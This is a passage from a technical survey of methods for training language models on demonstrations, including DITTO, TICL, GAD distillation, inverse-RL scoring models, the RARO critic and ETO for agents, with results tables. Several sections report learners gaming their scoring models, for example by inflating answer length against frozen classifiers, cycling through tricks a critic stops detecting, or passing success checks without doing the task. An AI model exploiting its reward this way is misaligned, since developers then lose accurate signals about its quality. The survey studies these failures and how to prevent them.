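$$\lambda\log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} = \log\frac{p}{\pi} + c, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \pi \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}^{\,\lambda/(1+\lambda)}\; p^{\,1/(1+\lambda)}.$$

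With $\lambda = 0.05$, the exponents are about 0.05 and 0.95. In the original printer example, with the untrained learner as the reference, the resting point would be 68%, 21% and 11%, compared with the demonstrator's 70%, 20% and 10%. The model would end up writing almost like the person, with a slight remnant of its original behavior. The few pairs between versions might push it further, but only in the direction it was already moving.

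### How stronger models changed the comparison

*Tuning-Free Personalized Alignment via Trial-Error-Explain In-Context Learning* (Cho, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), led by one of DITTO's co-authors, directly compared DITTO's texts with the real authors' own. It used the same two collections and asked GPT-4o which of two texts was more consistent with five samples of the author's writing. If GPT-4o couldn't tell the two apart, DITTO would win half the time. DITTO won 25% of comparisons against the students and 10% against the journalists.

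The table compares it with two larger models. TICL is their own method, which trains nothing and works entirely through the prompt.

| Method | Beats the student's own text | Beats the journalist's own text | Beats DITTO, students | Beats DITTO, journalists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DITTO on Mistral 7B | 25% | 10% | – | – |
| GPT-4o, examples in the prompt | 21% | 25.5% | 42.5% | 76.5% |
| GPT-4o, TICL | 31% | 28% | 53% | 82.5% |
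| Claude 3 Sonnet, examples in the prompt | 43.5% | 53.5% | 74% | 86.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet, TICL | 54.5% | 57% | 79.5% | 91.5% |

So by early 2025, a person could usually get closer to their own style by pasting seven samples into Claude than by training a small model with DITTO. This is weak evidence about how the two methods would compare on the same model, since nobody ran DITTO on Claude. Claude's results on the journalists' articles may also be inflated. It beat DITTO on them 54% of the time without seeing any examples, which made Cho and colleagues suspect that it had been trained on those articles. The students' results gave no reason to suspect this.

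TICL keeps DITTO's basic loop but changes how it uses the model's attempts. The model writes a text, compares it with the author's text and explains how the style differs. The attempt and the explanation then go into the prompt as an example of what to avoid. If the model judges that its attempt is as good as the author's, it leaves the attempt out. DITTO has no such check and would label that attempt as worse.

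On the students' texts, adding the failed attempts without explanations raised the win rate against the author by only 2.5 points for both GPT-4o and Claude. Adding the explanations raised it by another 7.5 points for GPT-4o and 8.5 for Claude. GPT-4o did worse with another model's failures. When its prompt was built from Claude's attempts, its win rate fell from 31% to 18%, below what it achieved with plain examples. Small models did poorly with TICL and kept imitating the texts marked as bad, so training is still the better option for them.

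When Claude wins more than half the time, the judge rates its texts as more typical of the author than the author's real ones. This is a kind of overshooting, and it doesn't mean the author would like Claude's texts better.

Prompting also has limits when the style is unusual and there is plenty of text to train on. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026) had professionally trained writers and language models imitate acclaimed authors. Expert readers strongly preferred the human imitations to those from prompted models, but their preference reversed after the models were fine-tuned on an author's complete works. According to *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), fine-tuning removed the "officious disembodied robovoice" of ChatGPT. The models were compared with human imitators, so these results don't show that a model can outdo the authors themselves. Fine-tuning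 on complete works also uses far more text than seven emails.

### Choosing the losing text

*Personalized LLM Decoding via Contrasting Personal Preference* (Bu, Jung and colleagues, 2025) uses pairs much like DITTO's but chooses the loser more carefully. For each text by the user, a generic model with no personal training writes three responses. The method scores each response by how much more likely the user's personal model is to write it than the generic model is, and uses the lowest-scoring one as the loser. DPO then trains the personal model further. During writing, the method also favors words to which the finished model gives a higher probability than the generic model does. Together, these changes improved overlap with the users' real texts by an average of 5.7% over supervised fine-tuning, though the gain was clear for reviews and tiny for news headlines.

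Choosing the response least like the user makes a false label less likely. But Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization*, object that such pairs are often too easy to teach the model much. They also warn that the DPO loss can improve while the writing suits the user less. Let $q^+$ and $q^-$ be outside scores for how well the winning and losing texts suit the user. At the start of training, one DPO update on the pair changes the expected score by roughly

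$$\frac{C\beta}{2}\,(q^+ - q^-),$$

where $\beta$ is DPO's usual parameter and $C$ is a positive constant. The formula assumes that the two texts pull the model's parameters in nearly unrelated directions. If the rollout suits the user better than the demonstration does, the difference is negative and the update makes the model worse for that user. Jin and colleagues therefore select pairs using the scores, and report better style than with standard DPO. But this brings back the need for a judge, in the form of a reliable scorer of personal style.

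Another approach makes the two texts differ only in style. In *Small Is Enough* (2026), a helper model rewrites each of the user's paragraphs in machine-like prose with the same content, and a small adapter learns to turn the rewrite back into the original. The method trains by copying, but its matched texts would also make good automatic comparisons, because a detail such as the mention of *Tenet* would appear in both texts and the model couldn't use it to distinguish winner from loser.

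Some methods drop the pairs. *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (2025) infers a written description of the user's preferences and puts it in the prompt. Adding the original samples to the prompt made the output follow the preferences more closely. *MIRROR* (2026) still trains on the model's own attempts, but it uses the user's reference text to guide those attempts instead of labeling them as worse.

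### Learning from edits

Writing assistants already collect real comparisons whenever someone edits a draft. The edited text may still be far from ideal, because people often fix one thing and move on. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of training on such data. Supervised fine-tuning treats the edited text as the target, so it works less well when the edits are incomplete, while DPO only requires the edited text to be better than the draft.

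They tested this with a language model playing the user. A thorough editor applied all of a hidden list of preferences, such as "brief" or "second person narrative", and a partial editor applied only some of them. A model trained on 10,000 to 20,000 edits then wrote new drafts for the thorough editor. The table shows how much editing those drafts still needed, relative to their length, so lower is better.

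| Training | Summaries, thorough edits | Summaries, partial edits | Emails, thorough edits | Emails, partial edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| DPO | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both losses together | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |

With partial edits, supervised fine-tuning gave almost no benefit on summaries, as the theory predicts. DPO handled partial edits better, but on summaries with thorough edits it did worse than no training. Combining the two losses worked far better on summaries than using either alone. The copying loss was likewise essential for Cai and colleagues' driving agent. Combining the losses did not help with emails, where DPO alone was as good or better.

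Misra and colleagues also tried keeping all the trained models and learning which one to use from how much editing each draft needed. This method had the smallest worst-case shortfall, though combining the losses came close. They did not test DITTO, and they used a simulated editor rather than real people. The simulated editor applies its list of preferences whenever it is asked to, but a busy person may accept a draft they don't much like, and the program would then have no record that they disliked it.

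## Training a separate scoring model on demonstrations and the model's outputs

SPIN and DITTO use the language model's own probabilities as the reward. Other researchers train a second network as a scoring model, as in generative adversarial imitation. They train it to rank demonstrations above the learner's responses. The learner then writes new responses, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The ideal score is still the log density ratio.

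A separate scoring model has two advantages over a DPO-style loss. It can score new outputs as the learner produces them, whereas a round of DPO trains on a fixed batch of rollouts. It also needs only the final answer, so the learner can reason at length first, even if the demonstrations include no reasoning. But the developer has to train a scorer as well as a learner, and keep either from getting too far ahead of the other.

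### Recognizing the author instead of judging the answer

A scoring model can learn to tell which model wrote a text without learning what makes the text good. In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) wanted to train small models on demonstrations from GPT-4. They point out that GPT-4's answers differ from a small model's in word choice and formatting as well as quality, so a scoring model can tell them apart by word choice and formatting alone. Supervised fine-tuning makes this more likely because it narrows the gap in quality.

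Their remedy keeps the demonstrations out of the scoring model's data. They fine-tune the learner on the demonstrations, then train the scoring model to rank the fine-tuned model's responses above the original model's. Habits that fine-tuning didn't change appear on both sides, so they can't predict the label. With enough data, the score becomes

$$r(y) = \log\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y)}{\pi_0(y)} + c,$$

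where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ the fine-tuned one.

Suppose fine-tuning moves the printer model halfway to its demonstrator, from 20% "restart", 30% "reinstall" and 50% "paper jam" to 45%, 25% and 30%. Training the fine-tuned model on this score with $\lambda = 1$ would give 72%, 15% and 13%. (This example isn't in the paper.) The score pushes the model further in the direction fine-tuning moved it. That helps if fine-tuning made the answers better, but it also strengthens any stylistic habits the model picked up from GPT-4.

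Sun and van der Schaar tested the score by having the fine-tuned model write several responses and keeping the highest-scoring one. The two-version scoring model chose better responses than scoring models trained on the demonstrations directly. GPT-4 preferred its choices to the fine-tuned model's ordinary answers in 68% of comparisons on harmlessness and 93% on helpfulness. Against the choices of a scoring model trained on human preferences, its choices won 42% of comparisons and lost 23% on harmlessness, and won 32% and lost 38% on helpfulness.

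That is a strong result for a scoring model trained without human comparisons. But choosing among a few responses is an easier test than reinforcement learning, which trains the learner on the score and is much more likely to find responses that the scoring model overrates. Sun and van der Schaar avoided repeated adversarial training because it takes a lot of compute and is often unstable.

### Ranking a teacher's answers above a student's

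Ye, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, trained the two networks against each other for distillation, which means training a small "student" model to behave like a stronger "teacher". Their teacher was GPT-5-Chat, which outsiders can use only by sending it prompts and reading its answers. *SODA* (2026), which proposes another distillation method, calls supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers the standard approach when only those answers are available.

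Ye and colleagues call their method generative adversarial distillation, or GAD. The scoring model, or discriminator, starts as a copy of the student with an extra layer that outputs a single number. It trains with the Bradley-Terry loss, and the teacher's answer is always the winner. Training starts with a warm-up pass through the data, in which the student copies the teacher's answers and the discriminator learns to rank them above the student's. The program then repeats four steps for two more passes:

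1. The student writes eight responses to each prompt.
2. The discriminator scores them.
3. The program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The student then trains to make responses with above-average scores more likely.
4. The discriminator trains on eight pairs, each consisting of the teacher's answer and one of the student's.

Step 3 is a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). It suits Bradley-Terry scores because subtracting the average removes the arbitrary constant that can differ between prompts.

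The researchers collected GPT-5-Chat's answers to 200,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. To evaluate a student, GPT-4o answered each test prompt, then rated both its answer and the student's out of 10. The score is the student's rating as a percentage of the two ratings' sum, so 50 means the two were rated equally. The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, scored 51.7, and its answers averaged 329 tokens.

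| Student | Score before | Score, SFT | Score, GAD | Tokens, SFT | Tokens, GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beat supervised fine-tuning for every student, and the largest student slightly outscored its teacher. On three other prompt sets, supervised fine-tuning lowered the 14-billion-parameter student's average score from 49.5 to 49.1, while GAD raised it to 51.0.

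The GPT-4o scores should be read with caution because students trained with GAD wrote answers 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's, whereas a perfect imitator would match the teacher's length. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, which may favor longer answers. Ye and colleagues also picked the version of each model with the highest GPT-4o score among those of acceptable length. Human judges preferred GAD's answers more than half the time in nearly all the comparisons, but people may also like longer answers.

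The method works better when both the student and the discriminator are warmed up first. For the 7-billion-parameter student, skipping the student's warm-up lowered the score from 50.8 to 49.7, and skipping the discriminator's lowered it to 49.0, slightly below plain fine-tuning. Using a discriminator larger than the student didn't help. Training the largest student took about 30 hours on 16 H100 GPUs.

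Ye and colleagues also tried the loss that scores one response at a time. It gave the smallest Qwen student a score of 47.9, compared with 48.9 for the pairwise loss. Wang and colleagues found that the one-response loss did better when they compared SPACE with SPIN, but neither method has a separate scoring model. Neither loss seems better in general.

### What happens when the scoring model is frozen

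In another experiment, Ye and colleagues trained the discriminator on a fine-tuned student's responses, froze it, and then trained the student on its scores. After about 300 steps, the student began writing answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When they trained the discriminator alongside the student instead, answer length did not grow out of control over thousands of steps.

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, used a scoring model simple enough to show how this kind of failure happens. It sees only eight features of a response: its length, ratings of its helpfulness and harmlessness from another language model, and how much of it falls under each of several topics. A logistic classifier combines these features, their squares and their products to estimate how likely the response is to be a demonstration. The demonstrations were 4,000 answers from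 GPT-5.1, half written for adults and half for children, and each audience had its own classifier. (Despite the paper's title, none of the demonstrations came from a human.)

Both classifiers gave length a positive weight. When the researchers froze them and trained a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on their scores, the model's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, a frozen classifier scored an unseen demonstration above one of the model's answers only about 8% of the time. When the researchers kept refitting the classifiers to recent answers, the average length stayed near 650 tokens.

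The next table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the trained model to the original Qwen model, leaving out ties.

| Starting point | Features | Frozen | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | With length | 67.0% | 72.1% |
| Original model | Without length | 83.2% | 84.6% |
| After SFT | With length | 58.1% | 85.8% |
| After SFT | Without length | 83.7% | 84.6% |

Freezing the classifier hurt almost entirely because the classifier could use length as a feature. Without that feature, a frozen classifier did nearly as well as a refitted one. For the original model, removing length helped far more than refitting did. A developer who already knows about a shortcut may therefore do better to hide it from the scoring model than to refit the model, but refitting can also counter shortcuts that nobody anticipated.

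Wiliński and colleagues also ran DPO on the same demonstrations, using the learner's outputs as the rejected responses. Starting from the fine-tuned model, DPO reached 82.0% and the refitted classifiers reached 85.8%, though their margins of error overlap. Fine-tuning alone gave 79.0%. Starting from the original model, DPO reached only 46.9%, compared with 72.1% for the classifiers.

But unlike DPO, the classifiers used an AI judge's ratings as two of their features. When the researchers trained the original Qwen model on the plain average of those two ratings, without using the demonstrations in the reward, it reached 72.4%. After fine-tuning, the plain average reached 73.8% on Qwen, which was worse than the classifiers, but 75.9% on the small model Gemma 3-4B, where the classifiers reached 61.8%. So it isn't clear how much the comparison with demonstrations adds to an ordinary AI judge.

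### Keeping some old comparisons

A discriminator that trains only on the latest responses stops detecting mistakes the student used to make, which can lead to the repeating cycles described earlier. In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) changed GAD so that half of each discriminator batch comes from a pool of the 4,096 most recent comparisons. The student still trains only on fresh responses.

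If $\pi$ is the current student, $h$ the mix of responses in the pool and $p$ the teacher, the ideal score becomes

$$r(y) = \log\frac{p(y)}{\tfrac12\pi(y)+\tfrac12 h(y)} + c.$$

In their example, the teacher gives answer A 80% of the time and answer B 20%, while the student has just shifted to 20% A and 80% B. A discriminator trained only on the student's fresh responses scores A 2.77 higher than B. If recent versions of the student gave each answer half the time, adding their responses to the training pool reduces the gap to 2.01, so a temporary shift affects the discriminator less.

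Because the pool includes old rollouts, it makes the score less accurate for the current student. Ma and colleagues prove that the total error falls if the pool reduces random variation by more than it adds in bias, but they assume this condition rather than derive it. The condition is plausible here because the pool covers only about the last 16 updates, during which the student changes little.

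They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and an 8-billion-parameter Llama student, three times with each method. Averaged over four sets of prompts, the pool added 1.0 to 2.0 points to GAD's score, depending on the student and on which of three AI judges scored the outputs. Without the pool, GAD beat supervised fine-tuning by 0.1 to 2.4 points, so the small change to the discriminator's data helped about as much as the switch from fine-tuning to adversarial training.

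Ma and colleagues also measured how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above a fresh one from the student. In one GAD run of 748 updates, it did so 89% of the time on average, compared with the 50% expected if the student matched the teacher. But GPT-4o had scored Ye and colleagues' student of the same size within a point of the teacher, so much of what the discriminator detects is probably not quality. Sun and van der Schaar had warned about this problem. The discriminator's accuracy also fell below 50% six times with GAD but only once with the pool.

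### A critic that reasons before it chooses

Adversarial training may be most useful for teaching models to reason. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning and a verifier, a program that checks whether the final answer is correct. Many tasks have no verifier but plenty of expert answers, usually without the reasoning behind them. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO both need the probability of the expert's answer $a$ to a question $q$. For a model that reasons first, this is a sum over every chain of reasoning $z$ that could lead to the answer:

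$$\pi(a\mid q) = \sum_z \pi(a,z\mid q).$$

Nobody can compute that sum, but reinforcement learning doesn't require it. The learner only has to write some reasoning and an answer, then receive a score for the answer.

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, get the score from a critic that also reasons. The critic reads the question, the expert's answer and the learner's answer, without being told which is which. It writes out its reasoning and then names one answer as the expert's or declares a tie. One language model plays both roles, learner and critic, and trains on both at once with GRPO. The rewards are:

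| Critic's verdict | Critic's reward | Learner's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Names the expert's answer | 1 | 0 |
| Declares a tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Names the learner's answer | 0 | 1 |

In the math setting, the critic earns 0.55 for declaring a tie. If it would pick correctly with probability $c$, choosing an answer earns it $c$ on average, so it does better to declare a tie whenever $c$ is below 0.55. When the two answers are equally good, the learner then receives a steady 0.6 instead of a random 0 or 1. Ordinary automatic comparisons would label the learner's answer as worse even if it were identical to the expert's.

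The researchers tested the method, called RARO, on three tasks. In Countdown, the model must combine four numbers to make 24, and GPT-5 supplied the expert answers. DeepMath is a collection of about 103,000 math problems. For poetry, the demonstrations were about 40,000 poems from the Poetry Foundation, and GPT-5 judged whether the model's poem or the published one was better.

| Method | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry, 7B model, wins against published poem |
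|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| DPO, best of three rounds | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Reward from the probability of the expert's answer | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| Reinforcement learning with a verifier | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

The DPO runs started from the fine-tuned model and ranked the expert's answer above one response per question, much like SPIN. On Countdown, accuracy fell from 40.4% after the first round to 32.2% after the third.

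RARO's lead seems to come mainly from reasoning. The fine-tuned Countdown model solved 40.7% of problems regardless of its token limit, because it had learned to answer directly. The RARO model solved 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens and 61.3% with a limit of 4,096. It tries one combination after another, notes whether each result is too high or too low, and stops when it reaches 24.

The math tasks are useful for measuring the method but aren't realistic applications. Their expert demonstrations are correct final answers, so a developer who has them can check the learner's answers directly, as in the table's last row. The method is intended for tasks like poetry. In the poetry task, the label is usually right, since GPT-5 preferred the published poem to the trained model's poem three times out of four.

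#### How the critic fails

Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov removed one part of the method at a time and retrained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on DeepMath.

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 41.3% |
| Separate models for learner and critic | 39.4% |
| No tie option | 38.6% |
| Critic judges one answer at a time | 36.9% |
| Critic doesn't reason | 35.9% |
| No old comparisons for the critic | 35.4% |

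Each figure has a standard error of nearly two points, so the evidence for the tie option is weak. The evidence for including old comparisons is stronger. Half of the critic's pairs normally come from a store of all past attempts. Without that store, the learner cycled through tricks that the critic no longer detected, and the critic eventually labeled every pair a tie. The result was no better than supervised fine-tuning, which scored 35.7%. A critic that didn't write out its reasoning also eventually labeled every pair a tie. These tests didn't include a frozen critic, but the run without old comparisons shows that continued training alone doesn't prevent exploitation.

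Even in the full method, the critic labeled about 70% of pairs as ties. Since the finished model solved only 41% of the test problems, many of those ties probably involved wrong answers that the critic couldn't distinguish from right ones. In those cases, the learner would have received a reward of 0.6 for a wrong answer. In the poetry task, both roles' rewards fluctuated throughout training, although the poems improved overall.

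Each RARO training step took 15% to 32% longer than a step with a verifier, and RARO needed more steps. The researchers used 32 H100 processors to train the 7-billion-parameter model, compared with eight for fine-tuning or DPO. But the critic is still useful after training. When the DeepMath model wrote 16 answers per problem and the critic chose among them in a knockout tournament, accuracy rose from 57.8% to 68.4%.

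### Agents whose attempts can be checked

When a language model acts as an agent, the environment can often report whether an attempt succeeded. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) uses these reports to compare an expert's recorded attempts with the agent's own, in a method called exploration-based trajectory optimization (ETO). The agent first learns to copy the expert, then tries each training task once. The environment gives each attempt a reward between 0 and 1. The program labels the attempt with the higher reward as better and discards the pair if the rewards are equal.

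This method allows the agent's attempt to be preferred to the expert's, instead of assuming that the expert is always better. An attempt that succeeds as well as the expert's is never labeled the worse of the two. The agent trains on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which doesn't need a separate scoring model.

Song and colleagues tested ETO with Llama-2-7B on WebShop (a simulated online store), ScienceWorld (text-based science experiments) and ALFWorld (simulated household chores). The table gives average rewards out of 100. The last two columns are for kinds of situations absent from training.

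| Method | WebShop | ScienceWorld | ALFWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the expert | 63.1 | 53.0 | 67.2 |
| Copying the expert and the agent's own successes | 63.6 | 54.3 | 66.4 |
| Reinforcement learning on the reward | 64.2 | 51.7 | 29.1 |
| ETO | 67.4 | 65.0 | 72.4 |

Adding the agent's successes to the imitation data helped little, so the failures seem to have contributed most of the gain. Reinforcement learning on the same reward did badly on ALFWorld, where the only feedback is success or failure. DPO was more reliable than reinforcement learning here, unlike in the reasoning experiments.

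Checking success didn't prevent the decline that also affects SPIN. Performance on WebShop and ScienceWorld fell from the third round on, and on ALFWorld the agent was already worse than plain copying after the second round. Song and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to a fixed set of expert attempts. The check also judges only whole attempts. When they compared single actions instead, using the final reward to decide which was better, the WebShop score fell to 8.3 with the usual settings. Gentler training raised it to 62.8, which was still no better than copying.

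An agent may also find a way to pass a success check without doing the task well. Wiliński and colleagues describe a 2026 method called VARL that combines a verifier with a scoring model trained on demonstrations, partly to make such tricks less rewarding.

Song and colleagues also tried training without an expert. They took a Llama model that hadn't been trained to imitate demonstrations and trained it on comparisons between its own WebShop attempts, ranked by reward. Its score fell from 17.9 to 12.5. Fine-tuning it on its own successes raised the score to 48.4, and then adding the comparisons raised it to 51.2. As in Raghavendra and colleagues' math experiments, the comparisons helped only after the model had learned the basics from examples.
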